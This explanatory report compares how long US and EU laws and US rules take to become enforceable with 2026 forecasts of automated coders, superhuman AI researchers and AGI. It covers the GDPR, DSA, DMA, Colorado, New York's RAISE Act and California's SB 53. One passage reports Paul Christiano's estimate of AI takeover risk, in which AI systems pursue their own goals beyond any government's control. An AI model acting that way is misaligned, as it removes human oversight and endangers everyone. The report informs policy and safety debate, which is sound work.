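# Legislative and regulatory lead times compared with short AI timelines

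## What is being compared, and how short are short timelines?

A law's lead time is the period from the first published bill or proposal to the day an authority can penalise someone for a breach. AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI, or some named milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The comparison matters because some forecasters now expect the main milestones before 2030, while major laws in the United States and the European Union often take years to pass and more years to become enforceable.

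In this report, short timelines put transformative AI within about three years, by the end of 2029. Longer timelines put it ten or more years away. A fair number of current forecasts fall between the two, in the early 2030s.

### The stages of lead time

Work on a law starts well before the public sees a text. In Washington, congressional staff, lobbyists and agency lawyers exchange drafts. In Brussels, the European Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, consults interested parties and assesses a law's likely effects before proposing it. Lead time excludes this preparation, so it understates how long a law takes from the first idea.

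Enactment comes next. The House and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most bills never get past committee. In the EU, the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the Commission's proposal and must then agree on one version.

An EU regulation then enters into force, normally twenty days after it is published in the EU's Official Journal. From that day it legally exists, but its duties may not bind anyone until a later date of application. The General Data Protection Regulation entered into force in May 2016 but applied only from May 2018. One law can also set different application dates for different duties. US statutes usually take effect on signature, though Congress often postpones particular duties.

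Many legal duties mean little until someone specifies what they require. A statute may require "appropriate" safeguards and leave an agency to decide what those are. In the US, the agency does this through rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule. In the EU, the Commission adopts supplementary acts, and standards bodies write technical standards that help a company show it complies. These bodies are private organisations in which industry engineers do much of the work.

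Rules also need a regulator that can enforce them. Operational capacity means the staff, expertise, procedures and legal powers that a regulator needs before it can supervise and penalise companies. A regulator with the power to fine but no investigators cannot fine anyone in practice. Lead time ends on the day a penalty becomes possible, so it excludes the further wait for the first actual penalty, which comes after an investigation and a chance for the company to respond.

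Some of these stages can overlap and some cannot. Enactment is a gate: no agency can issue a binding rule under a statute that does not exist. After enactment, three things can run side by side, namely the grace period before duties apply, the writing of detailed rules and the building of the regulator. Roughly, then,

lead time = E + max(G, R, C)

where E is the time from first proposal to enactment, G the grace period, R the time to write the rules on which the duties depend, and C the time to build capacity. Take invented figures of two years for enactment, two for the grace period, three for the rules and one and a half for capacity. The lead time is five years if the last three overlap fully, and eight and a half if each waits for the one before.

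With those figures, cutting the grace period from two years to six months saves no time, because companies and inspectors are still waiting for the rules. If the statute states the duty precisely enough that no further rules are needed, R drops to zero and the total falls to four years. Real cases fit the formula less neatly, because standards bodies sometimes start from a draft law before enactment, and a regulator often cannot hire until the legislature funds it.

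### Milestones on the way to transformative AI

AI timelines are harder to measure than legislative and regulatory lead times because transformative AI has no sharp date of arrival, so forecasters mostly predict narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a "superhuman AI researcher", the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI", the group's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

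The automated coder comes before transformative AI, possibly by years. Programming is only one part of AI research, and AI research is one occupation among many. Even AI that matched experts at all desk work would still have to spread through factories, hospitals and ministries. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence (systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task), and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt the third, since electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

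Even the forecasters who work with these milestones are unsure how far apart they are. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had to use judgement to adjust the group's model for the time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Halstead gave equal probability to capping this period at two, five or ten years or leaving it uncapped, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulated runs.

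### What forecasters said in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The main evidence was the "time horizon" that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures for each new system. This is the length of the coding tasks the system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four.

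By August the group preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

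The inputs are soft. They lean on surveys in which Anthropic's own staff reported how much faster AI made them, and the reported figure went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR's study of developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its numbers too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Put 1.2 into the formula in place of 2, keep everything else, and the date slips by about a year, to May 2029. The group's full model adds further effects, and each author then adjusted its output by judgement. The August forecasts for the automated coder were:

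| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Two of the three medians fall within the window for short timelines, but they are for the automated coder, a milestone that precedes transformative AI. The right-hand column matters as much because it shows that Lifland and Halstead both gave a one-in-ten chance that even this milestone is more than two decades away.

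All of these dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier posts were vague about this, and the forecasters had been making different assumptions until they settled on this one in August. It is a sensible baseline for asking what happens if nobody acts. But the dates are not predictions of what will happen if governments do act, and any measure that slows development, whether a statute or an agreement among companies, leaves more time for slower laws.

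A sharp revision came in November, when METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material has more than one plausible reading.

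Five days later, the AI Futures Project replaced its August forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. A forecast that moves this far in three months is a weak basis for a precise date, though every revision the group made in 2026 moved the dates earlier.

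Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave a starker warning that same week in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and no person or government can stop them. Christiano called the odds "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover in the next twelve months closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence in that period at about one in three if nobody slows down. These are one expert's judgements about a danger, and Christiano gives no date for transformative AI, but an AI that no government can stop would be transformative on any definition.

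Many informed people expect AGI to take longer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its panel of experts and practised forecasters. As Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the question defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median answer was 2050. This definition is demanding but checkable, and Lee contrasts it with the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

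The best argument for such dates concerns the step from superhuman AI research to expert performance in all fields. People with long timelines mostly doubt this step, because progress outside AI research may need data that has to be collected in the world, one field at a time. METR's evidence from Anthropic is about AI automating AI research, so it doesn't address this doubt. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the November forecasts go too far, despite having largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. Tadepalli finds a data bottleneck of this kind plausible but admits to not having thought it through, so the argument is a better reason to widen the range than to choose 2050 in particular.

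The LEAP survey also has two weaknesses. It predates the METR estimate by half a year, and forecasters of this type have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months of benchmark results cannot settle a question about 2050, though, because the long forecasts depend on the last and hardest tasks.

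Other estimates fall in between. In the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, says progress to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Short timelines are therefore a serious possibility, and well-informed people are confident in them, but the view is well short of a consensus.

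### The pacing problem and the sceptical argument

The worry that law trails technology is older than AI. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, trace it through two ideas. The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. The Collingridge dilemma, described by David Collingridge in 1980, is that a technology is easy to control while it is young and nobody knows its effects, but by the time the effects are plain, people and firms depend on it and it is hard to control.

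Legislators could make up for slow lawmaking by starting earlier, but they would then know less about what they are regulating. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Lead time makes the problem worse, because a law can be both informed and in time only if the interval between the effects becoming clear and control becoming too costly is at least as long as the lead time. If AI moves from first clear warnings to entrenchment in two years and a law needs five, legislators must either write the law before the effects are clear or see it arrive late.

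From here it is a short step to the sceptical argument about AI legislation, which has two premises:

1. Laws begun now will become enforceable only after transformative AI has arrived.
2. A law that becomes enforceable after transformative AI has arrived is worth little.

If both hold, new AI legislation is mostly wasted effort, whatever its content.

The timing premise is empirical, and it depends on when lawmaking starts as well as how fast it moves. A bill introduced next year faces the whole lead time, while a statute already in force may need only its rules and inspectors. The premise also depends on which milestone sets the deadline. Christiano expects that humans could lose control partway through a rapid run-up to superintelligence. If he is right, a law meant to prevent this must be binding before the run-up begins, so the arrival of transformative AI is too late a deadline. A law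 about unemployment or market power has longer, because those effects follow adoption. The probability that a law with a given lead time will meet its deadline cannot be calculated from a single median forecast date.

The value premise assumes that a law has an effect only through penalties, and it does not follow from any forecast. Companies may change their conduct before a duty binds them. The sceptic needs both premises, because someone could accept that every AI law now in draft will become enforceable too late and still think some are worth passing.

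## How long does a major law take from first draft to enforcement?

The EU's three best-known digital laws took 38 to 76 months to go from proposal to application. State AI laws in the US have taken 12 to 33 months, though part of that range depends on which starting date is used. Congress has not passed a comparable AI law, so the number of bills that pass is a more useful measure there.

### How a bill moves through Congress

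Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, which the chamber then normally refers to the committee that handles its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which ones get attention. A chosen bill may get a hearing, where agencies, companies and campaigners testify. It then goes to a markup, where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely hold a markup unless they expect to win that vote. Most bills die without a vote because the chair never takes them up.

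A bill that leaves committee needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders control in the House. Most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, but it requires a two-thirds majority, so it suits uncontroversial bills. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs the votes of three-fifths of senators to end debate and reach a final vote. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress rarely overrides a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

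Most of the time is spent waiting for a committee chair to take an interest or for enough senators to support the bill. The steps themselves are not slow.

Most bills never become law. By late October 2024 the 118th Congress had enacted 106 laws, about half as many as its predecessor had at the same point, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). House members alone had introduced more than 10,000 bills. In *US 117th Congress Data Exploration*, Heidenreich examined about 15,000 measures from 2021 and 2022 and found that 7% received a vote and 2% became law. During the 113th Congress (2013–14), Time magazine put the average share of bills that pass committee at 9.4%. These counts include many bills that their sponsors never expected to pass, so a serious bill backed by party leaders has better odds than 2%.

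Pending bills also expire when a two-year Congress adjourns for the last time, though they survive its recesses and the break between its two annual sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016). A sponsor who still wants the law must reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and goes back to committee. Drafts and hearing transcripts remain useful, but earlier votes do not carry over.

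Federal privacy legislation shows how a bill can lose its progress when a Congress ends, even with near-unanimous support in committee. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a rough counterpart to Europe's GDPR, by 53 votes to 2. House leaders never scheduled a floor vote, and the bill died in January 2023. Committee leaders from both parties published a successor in 2024, which died at the end of the next Congress.

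The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, according to the calendar in the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)*, and every AI bill still pending then will lapse. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September some House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Campaigning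 takes up much of the second year of any Congress, so a contested bill has well under two years to pass.

### What the 4.23% figure measures

*Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that only 4.23% of US AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 reached "any terminal outcome", which is not the same as passing.

An earlier poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin describes the method and includes the same figure. They collected 150 AI bills from Congress.gov, covering 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by where each had stopped. Their "action rate" is the share of bills that reached a terminal outcome, meaning Congress either passed them or voted them down. They put the rate for bills on all subjects at 6.25%. They count a bill that expired without action as having reached no terminal outcome, although expiry also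 ends a bill.

The 4.23% rate also doesn't match the poster's counts. Congress passed three of the 150 bills and declined one, for a total of four, or 2.7%, while 4.23% would be about six bills. Of the rest, 89 (59.3%) stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 13 reached the calendar of bills awaiting a floor vote and went no further, and 14 expired. None of the three that passed concerned AI safety.

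Three of the 150 AI bills passed. That is 2%, the same as Heidenreich's rate for bills in general, so AI bills may be failing at about the ordinary rate, though one or two more passes would change the comparison. The dataset also includes bills that Congress could still have passed after August 2025. And a bill-by-bill count can miss provisions that Congress folds into larger laws, such as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of that year's defence bill.

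The researchers also tested twelve features that might predict stalling. Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The researchers suggest that broad coalitions bring more debate. That is possible, but a single significant result from 150 bills is too weak to justify advising senators to turn away cosponsors.

Other counts also find that most failed bills stall in committee or run out of time. *AI Watermarking* (2026), an analysis of 43 US and EU measures on labelling AI-generated content, found that seven had become law. Ten of the 43 were federal bills, and none of those passed. Most of the measures that failed lapsed when a legislative period ended.

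In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues followed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. They also found that which committee receives a bill mostly determines whether it gets a floor vote, while bipartisan support matters most for whether it then becomes law. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI laws among the 1,065 state bills active in 2025, or 21%.

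### The EU's ordinary legislative procedure

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission sends its proposal to Parliament and the Council at the same time. At first reading, Parliament adopts a position, usually a set of amendments. If the Council accepts that position, the law is adopted. If not, the Council adopts its own position and the proposal goes to a second reading. If the two still disagree, a conciliation committee drawn from both tries to write a joint text for a third reading. The treaty sets deadlines of a few weeks or months for the later stages but none for the first reading, which takes up nearly all the time.

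In practice, Parliament and the Council rarely exchange formal positions in this way. Their negotiators meet with the Commission's in closed meetings called trilogues, agree on a text, and send it to both institutions for approval. The 2019–2024 Parliament held 973 trilogue meetings, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). It concluded 86% of its files at first reading and the other 14% at an early second reading, where the Council formally adopts a text already agreed with Parliament and Parliament approves it unchanged. No file has gone to a third reading since before 2014.

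The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated that, over the same period, files took an average of 17 months if they finished at first reading and 39 months if they finished at second. The overall average, weighted by those shares, is about 20 months. The previous Parliament's averages were nearly identical, at 18 and 39 months, so they have changed little in a decade.

These averages are a poor guide to a major law because they include routine files, such as uncontested technical updates, and count only completed procedures. They leave out failures like the ePrivacy Regulation, on the confidentiality of electronic communications. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, after eight years without agreement. US bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, but a new European Parliament normally takes up its predecessor's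 unfinished files, so an EU proposal can stay stuck for much longer.

### Three EU digital laws, dated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data. The Digital Services Act covers how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to their users. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, treat competitors and customers. The companies covered by these three major laws fought hard over them. The months in brackets are counted from the Commission's proposal.

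| Law | Proposed | Signed | Main duties bind | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 January 2012 | 27 April 2016 (51) | 25 May 2018 (76) | September 2018 (80) |
| Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 (22) | 17 February 2024 (38) | 5 December 2025 (60) |
| Digital Markets Act | 15 December 2020 | 14 September 2022 (21) | 7 March 2024 (39) | 23 April 2025 (52) |

Lead time ends at the date in the fourth column, which required some judgment because some laws took effect in stages. The Digital Services Act bound the largest platforms from late August 2023, 32 months after the proposal, and the other services it covers from February 2024. The Digital Markets Act formally applied from May 2023, but its main duties bind a company only six months after the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, and the first designations came in September 2023.

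The GDPR took 51 months to reach signature, and for most of that time Parliament and the Council had not yet begun to bargain with each other. Parliament took 26 months to reach a position, partly because its members had tabled nearly 4,000 amendments. The national governments in the Council then took another 15 months to agree among themselves. The trilogues that followed took only six months, and formal approval a little over four.

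The Digital Services Act moved more than twice as fast. Parliament and the Council both had positions after 13 months, and negotiators reached a deal three months later. The act was signed six months after that, once lawyers had checked the text, translators had put it into the EU's official languages and both institutions had formally voted. Even an unopposed proposal would have to go through these steps, though the institutions can shorten them when they want to.

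A two-year grace period then accounted for most of the rest of the GDPR's lead time. Europeans still had some protection during that period, because national laws based on a 1995 directive stayed in force until the GDPR replaced them. New rules for frontier models may have no older rules to replace, so the same lead time could leave a larger gap in protection.

The wait for a fine varied much more than the wait for application. What is usually counted as the first GDPR fine came in September 2018, less than four months after the regulation began to apply, when Austria's data protection authority fined a betting shop €4,800 because its security camera filmed too much of the pavement. That fine is a poor measure of how soon the law reached the companies that had worried legislators. The French regulator imposed the first large penalty, €50 million against Google, in January 2019, seven years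 after the GDPR was proposed.

The first fines under the other two laws were against large companies. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act 13 months after its main duties began to apply to them. The first fine under the Digital Services Act was €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising records and its handling of researchers' requests for data. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023, so the investigation alone took two years. A company that expects to win or delay such a case may continue a disputed practice throughout.

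### Colorado and New York

Colorado quickly enacted the first comprehensive state AI law. Legislators introduced SB 24-205 in April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it in mid-May. The act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending. Its requirements, which included risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, were due to take effect on 1 February 2026. The planned lead time from introduction to enforcement was 22 months, and nearly all of it was a grace period after signing.

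The main dispute over Colorado's AI Act began after enactment. Governor Polis had signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis, worried about costs to businesses and to state and local government, then called a special session, which produced only a postponement. The new effective date was 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

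The act did not take effect on that date either. A working group of lawmakers and state officials began rewriting it. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal court stayed enforcement while it considered a constitutional challenge that the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had joined. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act weeks before it was due to begin. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

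The replacement is narrower. It drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to the comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, and it limits developers' liability to the uses they intended or marketed. It also requires the state to write detailed rules, which the 2024 act had left optional. The original duties will never bind anyone, so they have no lead time. A long grace period gives companies time to comply, but also to lobby and sue, and in Colorado lobbying and suing during that period proved far more effective than opposing the bill had been in spring 2024.

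New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a different process but had a similar delay. Its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, and both chambers passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature soon passes a second one amending it. Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the RAISE Act's whole text with California's law or veto it. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the Californian text and kept some of New York's provisions.

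Lawmakers introduced the amendments in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. They narrowed the definition of covered developers, cut the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026). The delay was part of the December deal, since Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* already gave that date when Hochul first signed the act. From that day, large developers of frontier models must publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act will have taken 22 months from the original bill's introduction to take effect.

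### SB 53, and where the clock starts

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, went from introduction to enforceability in just under 12 months, the quickest of the state laws. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it less than nine months later, on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). It requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

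But Wiener had already spent most of 2024 on a stronger bill. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The legislature passed it in August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their use was, and asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. They published their final report in June 2025. The following month Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a much more modest bill, to add the transparency duties it is now known for.

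Measured from SB 1047, the lead time is 23 months, almost twice as long. It is 28 months if measured from September 2023, when Wiener published an outline of the idea as SB 294, and less than six months if measured from July 2025, when SB 53 first contained its main duties.

| Law and starting point | Clock starts | Duties bind | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its own introduction | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
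| SB 53, from SB 1047 | February 2024 | 1 January 2026 | 23 |
| RAISE Act, from introduction | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as first planned | April 2024 | 1 February 2026 | 22 |
| Colorado's replacement, from the 2024 act | April 2024 | 1 January 2027 | 33 |

Of the two main counts for SB 53, 12 months is roughly how long California needs once the main parties know each other's positions and the governor has signalled what he will sign. Much of that knowledge came from the fight over SB 1047, so 23 months is the fairer guide for a legislature taking up the subject for the first time.

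Even the longer count makes the process look faster than it was, because it treats SB 53 as a delayed SB 1047. SB 53 omits the audits and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, and a supporter of those duties would say the wait for them did not end in January 2026. Colorado's 33 months is likewise the wait for a lighter law than the one Polis signed in 2024. In both states, as in New York, getting a law into force meant accepting a weaker one, which a count of months does not measure.

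The starting point matters even more for Congress. A bill must pass in the Congress in which it was introduced, so no federal statute spends much more than two years as a bill, however long its supporters have been trying. If Congress passes a privacy law in 2027, it would have taken a few months counting from its own introduction, but about five years counting from the privacy bill that cleared committee in 2022. Records of enacted bills therefore understate how long major federal laws take, and they omit failed attempts.

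## How long does US rulemaking take, and what delays it?

Estimates of how long a US agency takes to write a significant rule range from 13 months to nearly eight years, depending on the agency and how the researchers measured it. Often at least half of that time passes before the public sees a draft.

Agencies never issue some of the rules that Congress authorises. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, matched statutes to the rules that several federal agencies issued over more than forty years. They found that agencies had issued binding rules in response to only about 40% of the statutory authorisations to regulate. Agencies were more likely to act when Congress ordered a rule than when it allowed one, and when it set a deadline. They still failed to issue a fair number of rules that Congress had plainly ordered. An AI statute that says an agency "may" set safety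 standards might never lead to any.

### From the statute to a proposed rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic sequence of proposal, public comment and final rule, usually called notice and comment. Congress and successive presidents have since added steps, most of which apply to "economically significant" rules, those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more.

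Rulemaking has no clear starting point. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that staff sometimes work on a subject for years before their agency formally opens a project (*Federal Rulemaking*, 2009). Agencies may also delay opening a project. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) examined 20 rules that Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write. The FAA started about 60% of them within six months but took at least five years to start a quarter of them.

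An agency that is unsure how to regulate can choose to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks the public for information before the agency drafts a rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for faster rules, found in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. The notice itself probably explains only part of the gap. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* notes that agencies may use advance notices mainly for rules that are unusually complicated or contentious.

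Next the agency drafts the rule and a preamble giving its reasons. If the rule is economically significant, a 1993 executive order requires the agency to estimate the costs and benefits of the rule and of feasible alternatives. The analysis behind the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2011 limits on mercury from power plants, for example, ran to more than 500 pages.

If a rule would have a significant economic effect on many small businesses, the Regulatory Flexibility Act also requires a separate analysis, and three agencies must consult a panel of small-business representatives. Officials at one of the three, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), estimated that the panel adds about eight months, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The analysis alone seems to add much less. According to Public Citizen figures that the group's president, Weissman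 (2016), gave a House committee, economically significant rules with no advance notice took an average of 2.3 years with the small-business analysis and 2.2 years without it.

Paperwork clearance can take longer. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. When the questions are part of the rule, as with a duty to report incidents, the agency can seek approval while it takes comments on the rule, so the two waits overlap. But an agency that wants to survey an industry before drafting a rule has to wait for approval first. OSHA officials told GAO that designing a survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. AI companies hold most of the information about their own models, so a regulator writing its first AI rule could easily face this delay.

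### White House review, comments and the courts

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, reviews a significant rule before the agency proposes it and again before the agency makes it final. OIRA generally has 90 days for each review. In 2025 it reviewed 449 rules, and a review typically took about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*.

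White House review seems to account for only a small part of the time rulemaking takes, though critics often blame it for delays. Legal Planet compared average review times with average rule durations in five of the years from 2002 to 2012 and found that formal review took 3% to 9% of the total for economically significant rules. That comparison appears to count only one review per rule, so the true share may be about twice as large. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that an older study of 150 EPA rules found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

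Neither figure captures the less visible parts of the process. OIRA staff can weigh in before an agency formally submits a draft, and an agency may spend months preparing for objections it expects. Individual rules can also stall, as when one worker-safety rule sat with OIRA for three years.

After the first review, the agency publishes the proposal. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but the 1993 order recommends at least 60 days for most rules. Reading and answering the comments takes much longer than collecting them. The EPA received about 700,000 comments on its mercury limits and more than four million on its 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The FAA took a median of about 15 months to finish a significant rule after comments closed. Congress had told it in 1996 to do this within 16 months, but the FAA then missed the deadline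 for more than half of its rules, according to GAO.

A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is "major", a category close to economically significant. Congress can cancel the rule by joint resolution during or after that wait. In 2001 it cancelled OSHA's ergonomics standard, which was meant to prevent muscle and joint injuries at work. OSHA had finished that standard only a year after proposing it by assigning nearly 50 full-time staff instead of the usual five, but other standards stalled in the meantime.

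Companies, states and campaigners can also sue. Cary Coglianese's *Assessing Consensus* (1997) found that about a quarter to a third of EPA rules ended up in court, not the 80% that scholars had long repeated. A lawsuit does not normally suspend a rule, though a court can stay it. The EPA's 2015 carbon plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court stayed it six months after the agency finished it and a later administration repealed it.

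The whole sequence can take more than a decade, as it did for mercury from power plants. The EPA moved to regulate these emissions in 2000 and issued rules in 2005. Environmental groups sued, and an appeals court struck the rules down in 2008. In 2010 the agency settled with the groups by promising new rules, which it issued at the end of 2011. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. The agency added a cost analysis in 2016, by which time most utilities had already complied. A study of rule durations would typically count only one or two of those sixteen years.

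### The duration studies

The best-known studies give very different answers:

| Study | Rules counted | When the clock starts | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 361 economically significant rules, 2005–14 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Median 401 days |
| Weissman | 736 economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Mean 2.4 years |
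| GAO, 2001 | 29 significant FAA rules finished in 1995–2000 | Formal start of the project | Median about 2.5 years |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules from four agencies, 2006–08 | Agency's estimate of when work started | Mean just over 4 years |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 significant OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice of the project | Mean 7 years 9 months |

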